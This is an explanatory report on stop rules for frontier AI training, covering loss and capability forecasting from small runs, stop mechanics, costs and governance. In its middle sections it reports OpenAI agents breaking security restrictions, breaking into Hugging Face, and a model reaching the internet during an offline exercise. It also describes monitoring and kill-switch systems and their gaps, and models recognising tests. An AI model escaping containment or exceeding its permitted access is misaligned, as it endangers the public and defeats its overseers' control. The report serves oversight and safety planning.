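In Hillebrandt's example, a developer with a better algorithm or dataset pauses training at 10^19 FLOP and tests the model. If it is already much better than the last frontier model, further training would bring a leap in abilities, and the developer can stop. Taken literally, this test would almost never stop a run. GPT-4 was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, so a model that beat it at 10^19 would need a training method over a million times as efficient. Even a major advance that cut the compute needed tenfold would only let a model trained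 with 10^19 FLOP match an older one trained with 10^20.

A better comparison is between the new model and one that the old recipe produces from the same compute. Even then, most tests of real ability are too hard for models this small. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) tested Delphi, a family of open models trained with one recipe on twelve amounts of compute. On the school-level math problems of GSM8K, every Delphi model below 10^22 FLOP scored between 0.5 and 2 percent. A model of that size trained with a far better recipe could score 1 percent too. The loss does improve measurably at this scale, so forecasts usually start with it.

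### Extrapolating the loss

The developer trains several small models with the new recipe, each with more compute than the last, and fits the formula

loss = E + A·C^(−α)

where C is training compute. E is the floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. A sets the size of the part above the floor, and α sets how fast that part shrinks. With α at 0.15, each tenfold increase in compute removes 29 percent of it. Putting the large run's compute into the fitted formula gives the forecast.

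*Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling*, an online chart, applies this method to the loss of Delphi models on mathematical text. It fits the formula to runs between 3 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^20 FLOP, then compares the forecast with held-out runs at 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP. The chart also offers a formula with no floor, but its loss forecasts are too low at very large compute, which would cause false alarms in a stop rule.

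Suppose the new recipe needs only 10^23 FLOP to reach the loss that the old one reached at 10^24. If this tenfold reduction in compute holds at larger scales, a run of 10^26 FLOP with the new recipe will match the old recipe at 10^27. But the reduction holds only if both recipes have the same α and floor. In the table, the old recipe has an α of 0.15, a floor of 0.5 and a loss of 0.9 at 10^23 FLOP. The new recipe has the same floor and a loss of 0.783 at 10^23 FLOP.

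| α of the new recipe | Its loss at 10^26 FLOP | Compute the old recipe would need | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.642 | 10^26 | None |
| 0.12 | 0.624 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 2.5-fold |
| 0.14 | 0.608 | 6.3 × 10^26 | 6.3-fold |
| 0.15 | 0.600 | 10^27 | 10-fold |
| 0.16 | 0.594 | 1.6 × 10^27 | 16-fold |
| 0.18 | 0.582 | 4 × 10^27 | 40-fold |

An error of 0.01 in α changes the estimated saving by a factor of 1.6, because the forecast spans three tenfold increases in compute.

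In practice the developer doesn't know the floor either, and must estimate E, A and α from the same few runs. Suppose the new recipe's losses at 10^21, 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP are 1.065, 0.900 and 0.783. The curve through these points forecasts a loss of 0.60 at 10^26. If the loss of the largest small run had been just 0.005 lower, perhaps because of a better-tuned learning rate, the forecast would be 0.57 and the saving would look more than eightyfold. If it had been 0.005 higher, the forecast would be 0.63 and the saving would look about twofold. Watching α alone would be misleading. In the eightyfold case the fitted α falls to 0.13, but the fitted floor also falls, from 0.50 to 0.43, and the lower floor has the larger effect on the forecast.

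More small runs would reduce this error. Runs at five sizes between 10^21 and 10^23 FLOP, with three random seeds each, would together use less than half a percent of the compute of a 10^26 FLOP run.

### From loss to test scores

The developer next needs to know what the forecast loss means for the model's abilities. The usual method is to plot earlier models' scores against their losses, fit a curve, and read off the score at the forecast loss.

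Anthropic's figures, as 机器之心 reports them, allow a rough check of this step. The "predicted" column comes from a straight line fitted to four released models (Fable 5, Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2).

| Anthropic's unreleased model | Pretraining loss | Predicted index score | Actual index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | 0.238 | 179.6 | 175.8 |
| September 2026 | 0.231 | 184.2 | 181.8 |
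| November 2026 | 0.225 | 188.1 | 186.3 |

The line is 2 to 4 points too high each time, even though it uses each model's actual loss. Four points is more than three months of progress at Anthropic's pace before Mythos Preview. The relationship between loss and capability scores also changes over time. 机器之心 reports that METR observed OpenAI's gains on the capability index speeding up much less than its improvements in loss in 2026. A conversion fitted to OpenAI's older models would therefore have overestimated what the newer ones could do.

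A developer can also forecast benchmark accuracy without first predicting the loss. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fits a law relating training compute directly to accuracy. This removes one source of error, but the fit still works only if the small models score above chance.

The forecast needs an interval, and *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) offers a statistical method for calculating one. This interval accounts for noise in the data, but not for the possibility that the new recipe follows a different formula. A developer can allow for that by widening the interval until it would have contained the results of most of the developer's earlier large runs.

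### The margin above the frontier

The rule then compares the forecast with a limit, which is the best existing model's score plus a margin chosen in advance. Suppose the best existing model came from the old recipe at 10^26 FLOP, and each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points to the index. The tenfold saving then puts the new model 10 points above the best existing model, and the two cases with an error of 0.005 put it about 3 and 19 points above.

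The central forecast triggers the rule if the margin is 8 points, but only the upper end of the range does if the margin is 15, so the rule must specify which figure to use. The upper end is safer, but using it would block many harmless runs when the forecast range is wide. The developer could instead estimate the probability of exceeding the limit. If the central forecast is 5 points below the limit and its standard error is 5 points, that probability is 16 percent. The developer can then weigh this risk against the disruption of a needless stop.

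The choice of frontier model as the baseline can matter as much as the margin. Anthropic's unreleased November model scored 186.3, while its best released model, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4. A run forecast to reach 188 would be 8.6 points above the released model but only 1.7 above the unreleased one. To keep developers from being surprised, the baseline should be the most capable model the developer has fully tested and prepared for, released or not. It should be a released model if the aim is to give the public time to prepare.

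A margin limits the gain from one model to the next but not the total gain. A developer could train a series of models, each 7 points above the last, without ever exceeding a margin of 8. The developer still needs capability thresholds to limit the total gain.

The limit could also be a fixed loss. Pachocki, writing for OpenAI, proposes that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. He expects new transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, and developers might soon reach a first limit set in that range. OpenAI's unreleased November model had a loss of 0.732, according to 机器之心. At the pace that Cotra and Denain measured, OpenAI would reach 0.70 about two and a half months later. Developers could use small runs to forecast whether the next large run would cross the limit.

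### How accurate loss forecasts have been

The best-known success is OpenAI's accurate forecast of GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of its compute. OpenAI also forecast how many problems GPT-4 would solve in part of the programming benchmark HumanEval, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. The forecasts of test scores were only partly successful. OpenAI left out the hardest HumanEval problems, and GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. On Hindsight Neglect, a test of whether a model can judge a decision regardless of its outcome, earlier models had done worse as they got larger, but GPT-4 did very well.

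Companies can choose to publish only the forecasts that succeeded. Marin avoided this problem by publishing its forecast before a run of 10^23 FLOP. It forecast a loss of 2.252 for a model with 129 billion parameters, of which 16 billion are active at a time (Liang, 2026, *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*). The finished model had a lower loss than forecast. An error in this direction would be dangerous for a stop rule, because the rule could underestimate the model's capabilities.

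Other evidence is less encouraging. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes a survey that found scaling-law estimates hard to reproduce, and unreliable when they came from small models. It also cites work that traces disagreements between the field's major scaling studies to their use of small-scale experiments. Forecasts like GPT-4's are possible when a team trains its small and large models in the same way and tunes each size properly, but any three small runs won't necessarily give a good forecast.

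The small runs must also use the new recipe. A line through the losses of OpenAI's models from 2022 to 2025 would have badly underestimated the improvement in 2026. OpenAI may have forecast its own runs well, since it could train small models with its new methods, but it has not published those forecasts.

### Why test scores are harder to forecast

The loss depends only on the probability a model gives to the text that actually comes next, while a multiple-choice score also depends on the probabilities of particular wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 2 percent and the most tempting wrong option 3 percent, with the rest spread over other possible text. After more training, the right option rises to 4 percent. The model now answers correctly if the wrong option has risen to 3.5 percent, but not if it has risen to 5 percent. The loss on the right answer is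 the same in both cases, so it can't show whether the model will answer correctly.

Averaging over many tasks cancels some of this unpredictability. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* tested forecasts on past models and found that compute predicted overall BIG-Bench and MMLU scores moderately well. Compute predicted scores on individual tasks less well, but still better than guessing or using each task's average. Forecasts for a stop rule are therefore more reliable for a broad index than for a single dangerous skill.

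Forecasts also improve when the small runs are closer in size to the large one. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) fitted several laws to tests where models write out their answers. The parameters of the law based on compute stabilized only in the last 1.5 to 2.5 orders of magnitude of compute. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, that means including models of roughly 3 × 10^23 to 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The parameters of a law based on the probability a model assigns to a written reference solution were stable over about five orders of magnitude. However, the laws were about equally accurate at forecasting the model trained with the most compute, so stable parameters did not guarantee a much better forecast.

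Some newer methods learn the shape of the curve from data instead of assuming a formula. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a small neural network on the checkpoints of open models. The network forecasts a model's later scores from its past scores and its losses on individual tokens. Its average error across 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the usual S-shaped formula. This method suits a stop rule within a run because it uses the curve so far. But the network learned from ordinary progress in open models, so its forecasts may be poor for an unusually effective training recipe.

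### Revealing an ability early by fine-tuning

If every small model scores at chance, a curve through their scores contains almost no information about when the ability will appear. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a way to get some. Their method has four steps:

1. Take checkpoints of a small model that cannot yet do the task.
2. Fine-tune copies on different numbers of examples of the task. The copies begin to score above chance at a higher loss than the original model would, which means earlier in training.
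3. Fit a curve to the relation between the number of examples and the loss at which the ability appears. With more examples, it appears earlier.
4. Extend the curve back to the few examples in an ordinary prompt. This gives the loss at which the model should gain the ability without fine-tuning.

Snell and colleagues fitted the curve to a model with 3 billion parameters and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion. On MMLU, they correctly forecast when ability would appear using 4.3 times less compute than the first model that had it. The factor was 3.9 on GSM8K and about 2 on two language-understanding tests. If an ability were due to appear at the end of a single run, a factor of 4.3 would let a developer forecast it at 23 percent of the planned compute, and a factor of 1.9 would allow the forecast just after halfway.

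They counted a forecast as correct if it came within 0.1 of the true loss, which is fairly generous. In another experiment, they forecast that Meta's LLaMA 2 models would begin to solve problems from APPS, a difficult programming benchmark, at a loss 0.15 below that of the largest model. They estimated that reaching this loss would take a model of about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, compared with 70 billion for the largest existing model. On that conversion, an error of 0.1 in loss corresponds to nearly a threefold error in model size. The main forecasts were well within the 0.1 limit, but nobody could check the LLaMA 2 forecast because Meta had not trained a model that large.

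The method forecasts when an ability will appear, but not how strong it will become, and it works on one task at a time. Snell and colleagues caution that fine-tuning may reveal less on tasks that require combining many skills, such as those given to AI agents.

### Giving small models hints

van Adrichem and colleagues got small models above zero by making the test easier. They showed the models part of a worked solution, or all of it with some words hidden. In a third method, a stronger model helped to choose each word. Scores rose smoothly as the amount of help increased, and more help had much the same effect as more training compute. The researchers could therefore fit one formula to compute and help together, then set the help to zero to forecast the score of a larger model on the ordinary test.

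The results are among the best so far. The third method used Delphi models of up to 10^20 FLOP to forecast the GSM8K score of a model with a thousand times as much compute, and came within 3 percentage points of the true score of 25.9 percent. An ordinary curve fitted to the same models was 13 points too low, and still 12 points too low after the researchers added models of up to 10^22 FLOP. Hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3 across several model families and harder tests of mathematics and expert knowledge.

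Ordinary curves can also forecast scores that are too high. For one family of Qwen models, a curve fitted to the two smallest models forecast that the largest would score near 100 percent on a mathematics competition, but it scored 12 percent. A stop rule using that curve would have blocked a weak model. The forecast made with hints was off by 3 points.

The accuracy of the Delphi forecast depended on repeating the small runs. The average error was 3.3 points with several seeds at most sizes, but 10.2 with only one seed. The method also needs problems with verified worked solutions, which are scarce for tasks at the frontier. Nobody has shown that it can forecast dangerous abilities. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest that for a long computer task, the hint could be the first part of a successful attempt, but they did not test this.

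### What early tests miss

A developer can forecast scores only on tests it has. OpenAI could tell from a forecast loss of 0.70 that a large step was coming, but not whether the new model would be good at designing drugs or breaking into banks.

Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) proposes using the simpler skills that a dangerous action requires as early tripwires. These skills are easier to forecast than the full ability because small models may already have some of them.

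Even a known ability may be slow to appear. Hillebrandt warned that the loss improves early in training while abilities improve later, and that a better model may look no better than others until midway through. A single early test could therefore give false reassurance, so the developer should repeat the forecast as the run proceeds.

Reinforcement learning causes a bigger error, since a forecast from pretraining alone would have missed nearly all of the gain from GPT-4o to o3. A developer could also test its reinforcement learning on small models, but there is little public evidence on how well the gains carry over to large ones. Caputo (2025) anticipated part of this problem in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, arguing that regulators could no longer judge a coming model mainly by the scale of its pretraining. Caputo also thought that pretraining might be nearing its limits,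 but OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall much faster the following year.

A rule that covers only pretraining could also encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, a concern Lorica attributes to Anthropic. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks relying more on reinforcement learning could be more dangerous, because intense training on a badly designed reward can amplify misbehaviour. His preliminary evidence is that, among four recent Claude models, those with stronger pretraining showed less misaligned behaviour in automated audits. However, the strongest was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested.

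Finally, some recipes help only at scale. Suppose a new recipe has the same floor as the old one but an α of 0.18 instead of 0.15. At 10^21 FLOP, the part of its loss above the floor is 5 percent larger than the old recipe's, and at 10^19 the gap is much wider. The two curves cross at about 5 × 10^21 FLOP. At 10^26, the old recipe would need seven times as much compute to match the new one. A developer that compared the recipes at only one small size would see no reason to worry. Comparing several sizes would reveal the steeper slope if the runs were precise enough. But no small run can reveal a method that has no effect until a model is large.

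### Declining to start the large run

Small runs let a developer act before the large run begins. If the forecast capability is too high, the developer can cancel the large run and lose only the compute used for the small ones, and there is no dangerous model to steal or misuse. Stopping partway through the large run wastes more compute and leaves a partly trained model that may already be dangerous.

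However, the evidence is better partway through the run. A forecast from 10^23 to 10^26 FLOP covers a thousandfold increase in compute, while a forecast from a quarter of the way through the run covers only a fourfold increase. In the table of α values, an error of 0.01 changed the estimated saving by a factor of 1.6 over the thousandfold increase, but the same error changes it by only about 10 percent over the fourfold one. Developers that stop or cancel only when the evidence is strong will therefore tend to act late. But cancelling costs less than stopping, so a lower probability of overshoot can justify it.

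The developer can also start a smaller run. With the tenfold saving and a margin of 8 points, the run can use up to 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP under the central forecast. If the rule uses the upper end of the range, the limit falls to about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, less than a fifth of the planned run. The finished model then provides a data point at a much larger scale for the next forecast. This option is closest to Hillebrandt's original advice, and it lets the developer keep the recipe without risking the full run.

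Anthropic, a frontier developer, has postponed a training run, though not because of a capability forecast. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that the company moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks. The stated reasons were to protect the model's weights (its parameters) from theft and to improve its alignment. Tech Trenches objects that outsiders cannot check the delay because they never saw the original date and will not see the run begin. The same objection would apply to a run cancelled because of a secret forecast. A developer could partly answer it by recording the forecast before training, as Marin did, along with the margin and the data behind it, so that an auditor could later compare them with the finished model.

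## Carrying out a stop, resuming, and what it costs

After an alarm, software or staff have to halt the run, keep the right checkpoints and decide whether training may continue. The best public record of how this works comes from OpenAI, which paused some of its most advanced training twice in 2026. It did so because its AI agents had broken through security restrictions and, in August, also because an upcoming model might have reached a fixed capability threshold. Neither pause followed a jump or bend in a capability curve.

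### The August pause

In July 2026, during a security evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped its frontier models from generating output in research jobs that could run code or use tools with a path to the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed each job to decide which could safely resume.

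On 7 August OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level for its upcoming model, Astra, and tightened security around the model's development. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August, while staff trained and tested at a smaller scale to check the model's behaviour and the safeguards.

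### The automatic stop that failed

On 20 September a research model reached the internet during a training exercise that was supposed to be offline. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. An automatic stop should have ended the run, but it failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

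The human response was slow too. In August, OpenAI had said it expected staff to pause an activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that an alert was false. On that schedule, the run should have ended about two hours earlier. Perhaps the person who acknowledged the alert assumed the software had already stopped the run. A stop system can guard against this by checking that the job has ended and paging staff again if it hasn't.

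OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that the halt lasted 11 days. Training resumed on 1 October with the models offline, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

### Who receives the alarm, and how long they have

OpenAI's August post describes layered monitoring. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it generates and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which use more compute to examine the model's reasoning, its tool use and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something concerning. If the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, which starts their 30 minutes.

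Under this rule, staff need proof to continue but not to pause. A stop based on test scores could use the same default, but it would need a deadline longer than 30 minutes. An agent with internet access can do a lot of damage in an hour, but most models' abilities change little in that time, which is only 0.04 percent of a 100-day run. Staff can also rarely explain a jump in scores that fast. They can find out within minutes whether someone changed the learning rate, but retesting a checkpoint on new questions may take hours or days.

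A 30-minute deadline would therefore turn nearly every capability alarm into a hold. That is acceptable only if the developer has corrected the rule for the many tests it runs, so that false alarms are rare.

A capability alarm should also go to different people. The people who run the benchmarks need it because they know whether a test or server has changed, as do the training engineers, who know about changes to the training recipe. Security staff should get the alarm at the same time, because the latest checkpoint may need better protection before anyone knows whether the capability gain is real.

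### What the stop switches off

In November OpenAI announced a central system for stopping research jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* gives 35 seconds as the longest delay between a decision to intervene and the end of the model's output. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes the process:

1. When a researcher starts a job, its code requests a unique ID from Control Room. If the model will act as an agent, the job also needs an approved safety case, a structured argument that the risks are acceptable.
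2. Each time the job needs output from a model, it sends its ID to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
3. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue.
4. To stop the job, a monitoring system tells Control Room to terminate its ID, and the engine refuses further requests.

Caching causes the delay because an engine reuses a recent approval for a short time instead of checking every request. OpenAI put the control in the inference engines because research code varies widely and changes often, which would make a stop built into each job less reliable.

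The Insider reports that the monitor, itself an AI model, can order Control Room to stop a job. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has not published how often the system stops jobs or how many of those stops were false alarms.

CIOL also points out that the research program can keep running after Control Room cuts off its access to the model's output. This hardly matters in reinforcement learning, where the model learns from its own attempts and would soon have nothing new to learn from. But blocking output would not halt a pretraining run, which learns from existing text and doesn't need the model to generate anything. A capability stop therefore has to end the training program itself or take away its accelerators, the specialised chips that do the calculations. It also has to prevent the software that restarts crashed runs from restarting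 this one, as Tran and Dang's monitor did with a marker on disk.

Stopping a training run may leave copies of the model running in other jobs. If a checkpoint has gained a dangerous ability, the copies that staff are using for evaluation or to write code have it too. The rule should specify in advance which copies to stop. OpenAI made that decision after the September incident had begun, when it extended the pause from one run to all its most capable models.

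If Control Room breaks down, the engines refuse every request, which engineers call failing closed. A capability stop should likewise halt training when a scheduled test score doesn't arrive. Otherwise, a crashed benchmark, or an engineer who switches it off, would keep the stop from triggering. If the testing system were unavailable 0.1 percent of the time, failing closed would add about two and a half hours to a 100-day run.

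September's failure is also a good argument for drills, because a stop that rarely triggers can be broken for months without anyone noticing. A one-hour test stop every week would take up about 0.6 percent of a 100-day run and show whether the run halts and restarts properly.

### Which checkpoints to keep

The software should save a checkpoint before it halts the run, because the model may have changed since the checkpoint that set off the alarm. Investigators also need that earlier checkpoint, and one from before the apparent break so they can compare the model's abilities and have a place to restart from.

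The saved files have to include the model's parameters, the running averages that determine the size of each update, and the run's position in the data and the learning-rate schedule. If the averages or the position are missing, restarting can disturb the loss curve and cause another alarm.

Halting a run doesn't make the saved model less capable, so a checkpoint with a new cyberattack ability is still worth stealing. Deleting it would remove that risk but destroy the best evidence of what happened. After the July break-in, OpenAI quarantined the trained weights of the model involved, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI admits to 'wiki incident'* (2026). Quarantine is usually the better choice at first, since a developer can delete the checkpoint later but can't easily recreate it.

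### Holding, rolling back, slowing down or starting again

Suppose an alarm sounds on day 50 of a 100-day run on 100,000 accelerators. At an assumed $2 per accelerator-hour, the run costs $4.8 million a day. The table gives the compute lost under four responses, assuming that idle accelerators do no other work.

| Response | What happens | Days lost | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | A three-day halt, then training resumes from the same point | 3 | $14 million |
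| Roll back | A three-day halt, then training repeats from day 45 | 8 | $38 million |
| Slow down | Ten days on a tenth of the accelerators | 9 | $43 million |
| Abandon | A three-day halt, then a new run from the beginning | 53 | $254 million |

A hold suits an alarm that is probably false, because it preserves everything if the investigation finds nothing wrong.

Rolling back makes sense when investigators know roughly when the problem began and can change whatever caused it. If bad data or a faulty chip caused the jump, they can remove it and repeat those five days. If the ability is a normal result of the recipe, repeating the same training will probably produce it again, much as every run of the two largest Pythia models learned the same task.

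Slowing down gives testers ten times as long to examine each stretch of training and frees 90,000 accelerators for other work, but the model keeps learning. OpenAI reduced scale more safely in August by running smaller training jobs and leaving the largest one on hold.

Abandoning a run is expensive, but TechSpot reports that OpenAI will not resume training the model involved in the September incident and plans a fresh run with improvements to alignment. Rolling back to an earlier checkpoint would have taken less compute, but OpenAI would have needed to know when the model acquired the tendency to test its restrictions. A capability curve sometimes shows when a change happened, but a behaviour that staff discover through an incident may have been developing for weeks.

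A developer may not have to restart training from the beginning. If reinforcement learning takes up the last 20 days and the pretrained model is sound, the developer can return to the end of pretraining and lose at most 20 days of training, or $96 million. This doesn't help if the model gained the worrying ability during pretraining.

### Evidence for a restart

OpenAI set two conditions for ending the September pause. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* quotes the company as saying it would first confirm that it had closed the gap in its network restrictions, then do more red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat the safeguards. These are sensible conditions for a security failure, which engineers can repair. A real gain in ability leaves nothing to repair, so the conditions for a restart depend on what investigators find:

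| Finding | Evidence needed | How training can continue |
|---|---|---|
| A lucky score or faulty test | The jump disappears on new questions or a corrected test | From the same checkpoint |
| A planned change to the training | A copy trained without the change shows no jump | From the same checkpoint, with a new baseline |
| A hardware fault | The jump disappears when other machines repeat the training | From before the fault |
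| A real gain in ability | Tests find no serious new danger, or safeguards can handle it | From the same checkpoint, with closer testing |
| No explanation | The evidence is still insufficient | Not yet |

The fourth row is the hardest to satisfy, and Astra is the closest precedent. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI concluded after further tests that the model met the Critical threshold. It had delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened and tested its protections. Because the tests had confirmed the worrying ability, OpenAI's case for continuing rested on better safeguards.

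OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published three days before training resumed, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company admits that AI safety cases are not yet as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, and calls that standard an aspiration.

Safety cases could give a capability stop a clearer purpose. OpenAI's safety case for the September run assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, so it no longer justified the run once the model did. A safety case could likewise state the highest level of ability for which its safeguards are adequate. A score above that level would halt the run, and the developer would have to write a new case before restarting. Justifying the stop would require showing only that the old case no longer applied, not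 that the model was dangerous.

The decision to restart also has to account for the training still to come. If a model is safe at day 50 but improving three times as fast as before, tests of the day-50 checkpoint provide little evidence about whether it will be safe at day 70. The developer could approve only the next 5 percent of the run, then test again.

Outside assessors may soon provide some of the evidence. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will assess alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which may be the one it held in August. Assessors will be able to examine checkpoints, source code and training data as needed. This is much better access than they would get from a finished model, but an alignment assessment won't necessarily explain a bend in a capability curve.

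### Monitoring and testing

OpenAI estimated in August that its new monitoring took about 20 percent as much compute as the inference it monitored, where inference means running the model to generate output. If inference takes 60 percent of the compute in a reinforcement learning stage, monitoring adds 12 percent to that stage's compute. For a 20-day stage at $4.8 million a day, that is about $11.5 million. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI will not bill customers for the monitoring.

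This monitoring detects bad behaviour, so a capability stop needs separate tests. On the earlier estimates, these tests use 2.7 to 10 percent of the run's compute, depending on how often they run. For a 100-day run costing $480 million, that is $13 million to $48 million.

The closer schedule adds a few dozen tests and costs $35 million more. A six-week stop with no other use for the accelerators would cost about $200 million, so the extra tests would pay for themselves on compute alone if they reduced the chance of such a stop being needless by 18 percentage points.

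### Idle accelerators

The figure for a six-week stop comes from a simple calculation:

100,000 accelerators × $2 × 24 hours × 42 days = $201.6 million

The cost of the stop is proportional to the assumed price. It would be about $100 million at $1 an hour and about $400 million at $4. A company that owns its accelerators has already paid for them, so its loss is the value of the work they would otherwise have done.

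Reassigning accelerators can reduce the loss considerably. If 70 percent of them move to other work worth 80 percent as much, the company recovers 56 percent of the value, and the six-week stop costs $89 million. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI shifted resources towards safety during its August slowdown. OpenAI also moved safety and alignment jobs to its new secure environments before other work, so the pause may have sped up some of the research needed to end it.

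A security pause can block the jobs that would have used the spare accelerators, as it did when OpenAI suspended tool use across its most capable models. A capability stop on one run is less disruptive to those jobs because older models can keep working. The developer must still make sure that no one uses the spare accelerators to train a near-copy of the halted model.

### Delay and lost ground

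Releasing a model late can cost its developer more than leaving accelerators idle. Suppose a model would earn $5 million a day in gross profit for six months, until a rival's release made it obsolete on a fixed date. A six-week delay would remove 23 percent of that period and lose $210 million in gross profit. The loss would be much smaller if the rival were also late or customers waited.

Six weeks of progress amounted to about 3 points on Anthropic's capability index at its 2026 pace, or about 1.6 at the earlier one. A 3-point lead would be noticeable for a rival, but it is smaller than the gain Anthropic made with Mythos Preview alone. The developer keeps any research it completes during the stop, so it may recover some of the lost time.

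OpenAI says pausing training and evaluation put it at a competitive disadvantage. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the company cites the pause as an example of a safety decision it had to make without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards.

The two leading companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, took different positions at first. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in mid-August Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios noted that the disagreement could put the companies on different release schedules while both were preparing to go public. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic had also paused some training by early September, so OpenAI's apparent disadvantage may not have lasted long.

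### Anthropic's postponed pretraining

Anthropic later postponed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks, a longer delay. InfoCom reports that the company said the decision was unrelated to any security incidents. Anthropic's stated reasons were preventing theft of the weights and improving alignment, neither of which concerns a jump in ability.

Postponing a run is cheaper than interrupting one, because the developer can plan other work for the accelerators. If Anthropic kept 90 percent of the value of a cluster like the one above, a six-week postponement would cost about $20 million in compute instead of $200 million. The main drawback would then be the delay in getting the new model.

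### How cost can weaken the rule

A costly stop gives staff a reason to avoid it, even if they take the danger seriously. They can see the company losing $4.8 million a day, while the danger is uncertain and would mostly affect people outside the company. By the C/(C + L) rule, a stop that costs $200 million and would prevent a $20 billion loss is worthwhile once the probability of danger passes 1 percent. If the company would bear only a tenth of that loss, the stop is worthwhile for the company only above about 9 percent. At probabilities between these two thresholds, the company has a financial reason not to make a stop that would benefit society overall.

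Staff can act on that incentive before the run begins by choosing a trigger that is unlikely to go off. Raising the alarm level is a legitimate correction for running hundreds of tests, but it also makes the rule miss more real jumps. A team that disliked interruptions could make the same change for the same stated reason. It could also find good reasons to use fewer benchmarks, leave longer gaps between tests or set a wider margin above the frontier.

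After an alarm, engineers can easily find an innocent explanation without anyone lying. Suppose they have made five unrelated changes since the last test, and each has a 20 percent chance of seeming to account for the jump by coincidence. The chance that at least one will seem to fit is 67 percent. A tired team with a release date will tend to stop looking once it has found an explanation, much as Bova and colleagues describe teams dismissing early warnings under deadline pressure.

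OpenAI's 30-minute rule protects against this by requiring conclusive evidence that an alert is false. But the research team is among those who judge the evidence, and its own work stops if the alert stands. Requiring an experiment is a better protection than excluding the team, whose members know the run best. If the team blames new data for a jump, it can train a copy from the earlier checkpoint without that data and see whether the jump disappears. Any change to the trigger should also wait until the next run, so that nobody can raise the limit because the model has just passed it.

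OpenAI's pauses are some evidence that a developer will accept these drawbacks, but both followed security breaches that were hard to dismiss. A bend in a private capability curve puts much less pressure on managers to stop, and outsiders may never learn about it. No developer is known to use such a capability trigger, so there is no record of how staff respond to one.

Staff have less motive to avoid the first response if it is cheap. A one-day hold risks $4.8 million on an alarm that may be false, compared with $200 million for a six-week stop. If the developer has already planned a day of testing at that point in the run, the hold may add almost no cost. The motive to avoid stopping returns when the investigation finds a real gain and the hold has to become a long stop.

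## Who sets the rule and who can override it

A company that installs an automatic stop would normally also choose its trigger, run the tests and decide when training restarts. Because a long stop is expensive, the rule is worth little unless someone can hold the company to it. Auditors and governments could take over some of these decisions, but as of the end of 2026, companies still make nearly all of them.

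### What the leading developers have promised

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy was that if a model reached a certain threshold, the company would stop training unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* calls this a binary trigger. In the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promises to delay development in only two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, meaning one that meets the company's threshold for automating or dramatically accelerating research.

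- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

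If a close rival is careless, neither promise applies, and Anthropic says only that it "would strongly consider pausing". It reasons that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. In November, Anthropic said it had met the acceleration threshold, so whether it must delay now depends mainly on its rivals. OpenAI is probably too close for the first promise to apply.

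Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether development continues. If their case for continuing relies heavily on the risk that rivals' models pose anyway, they also need approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that chooses some of the board's members.

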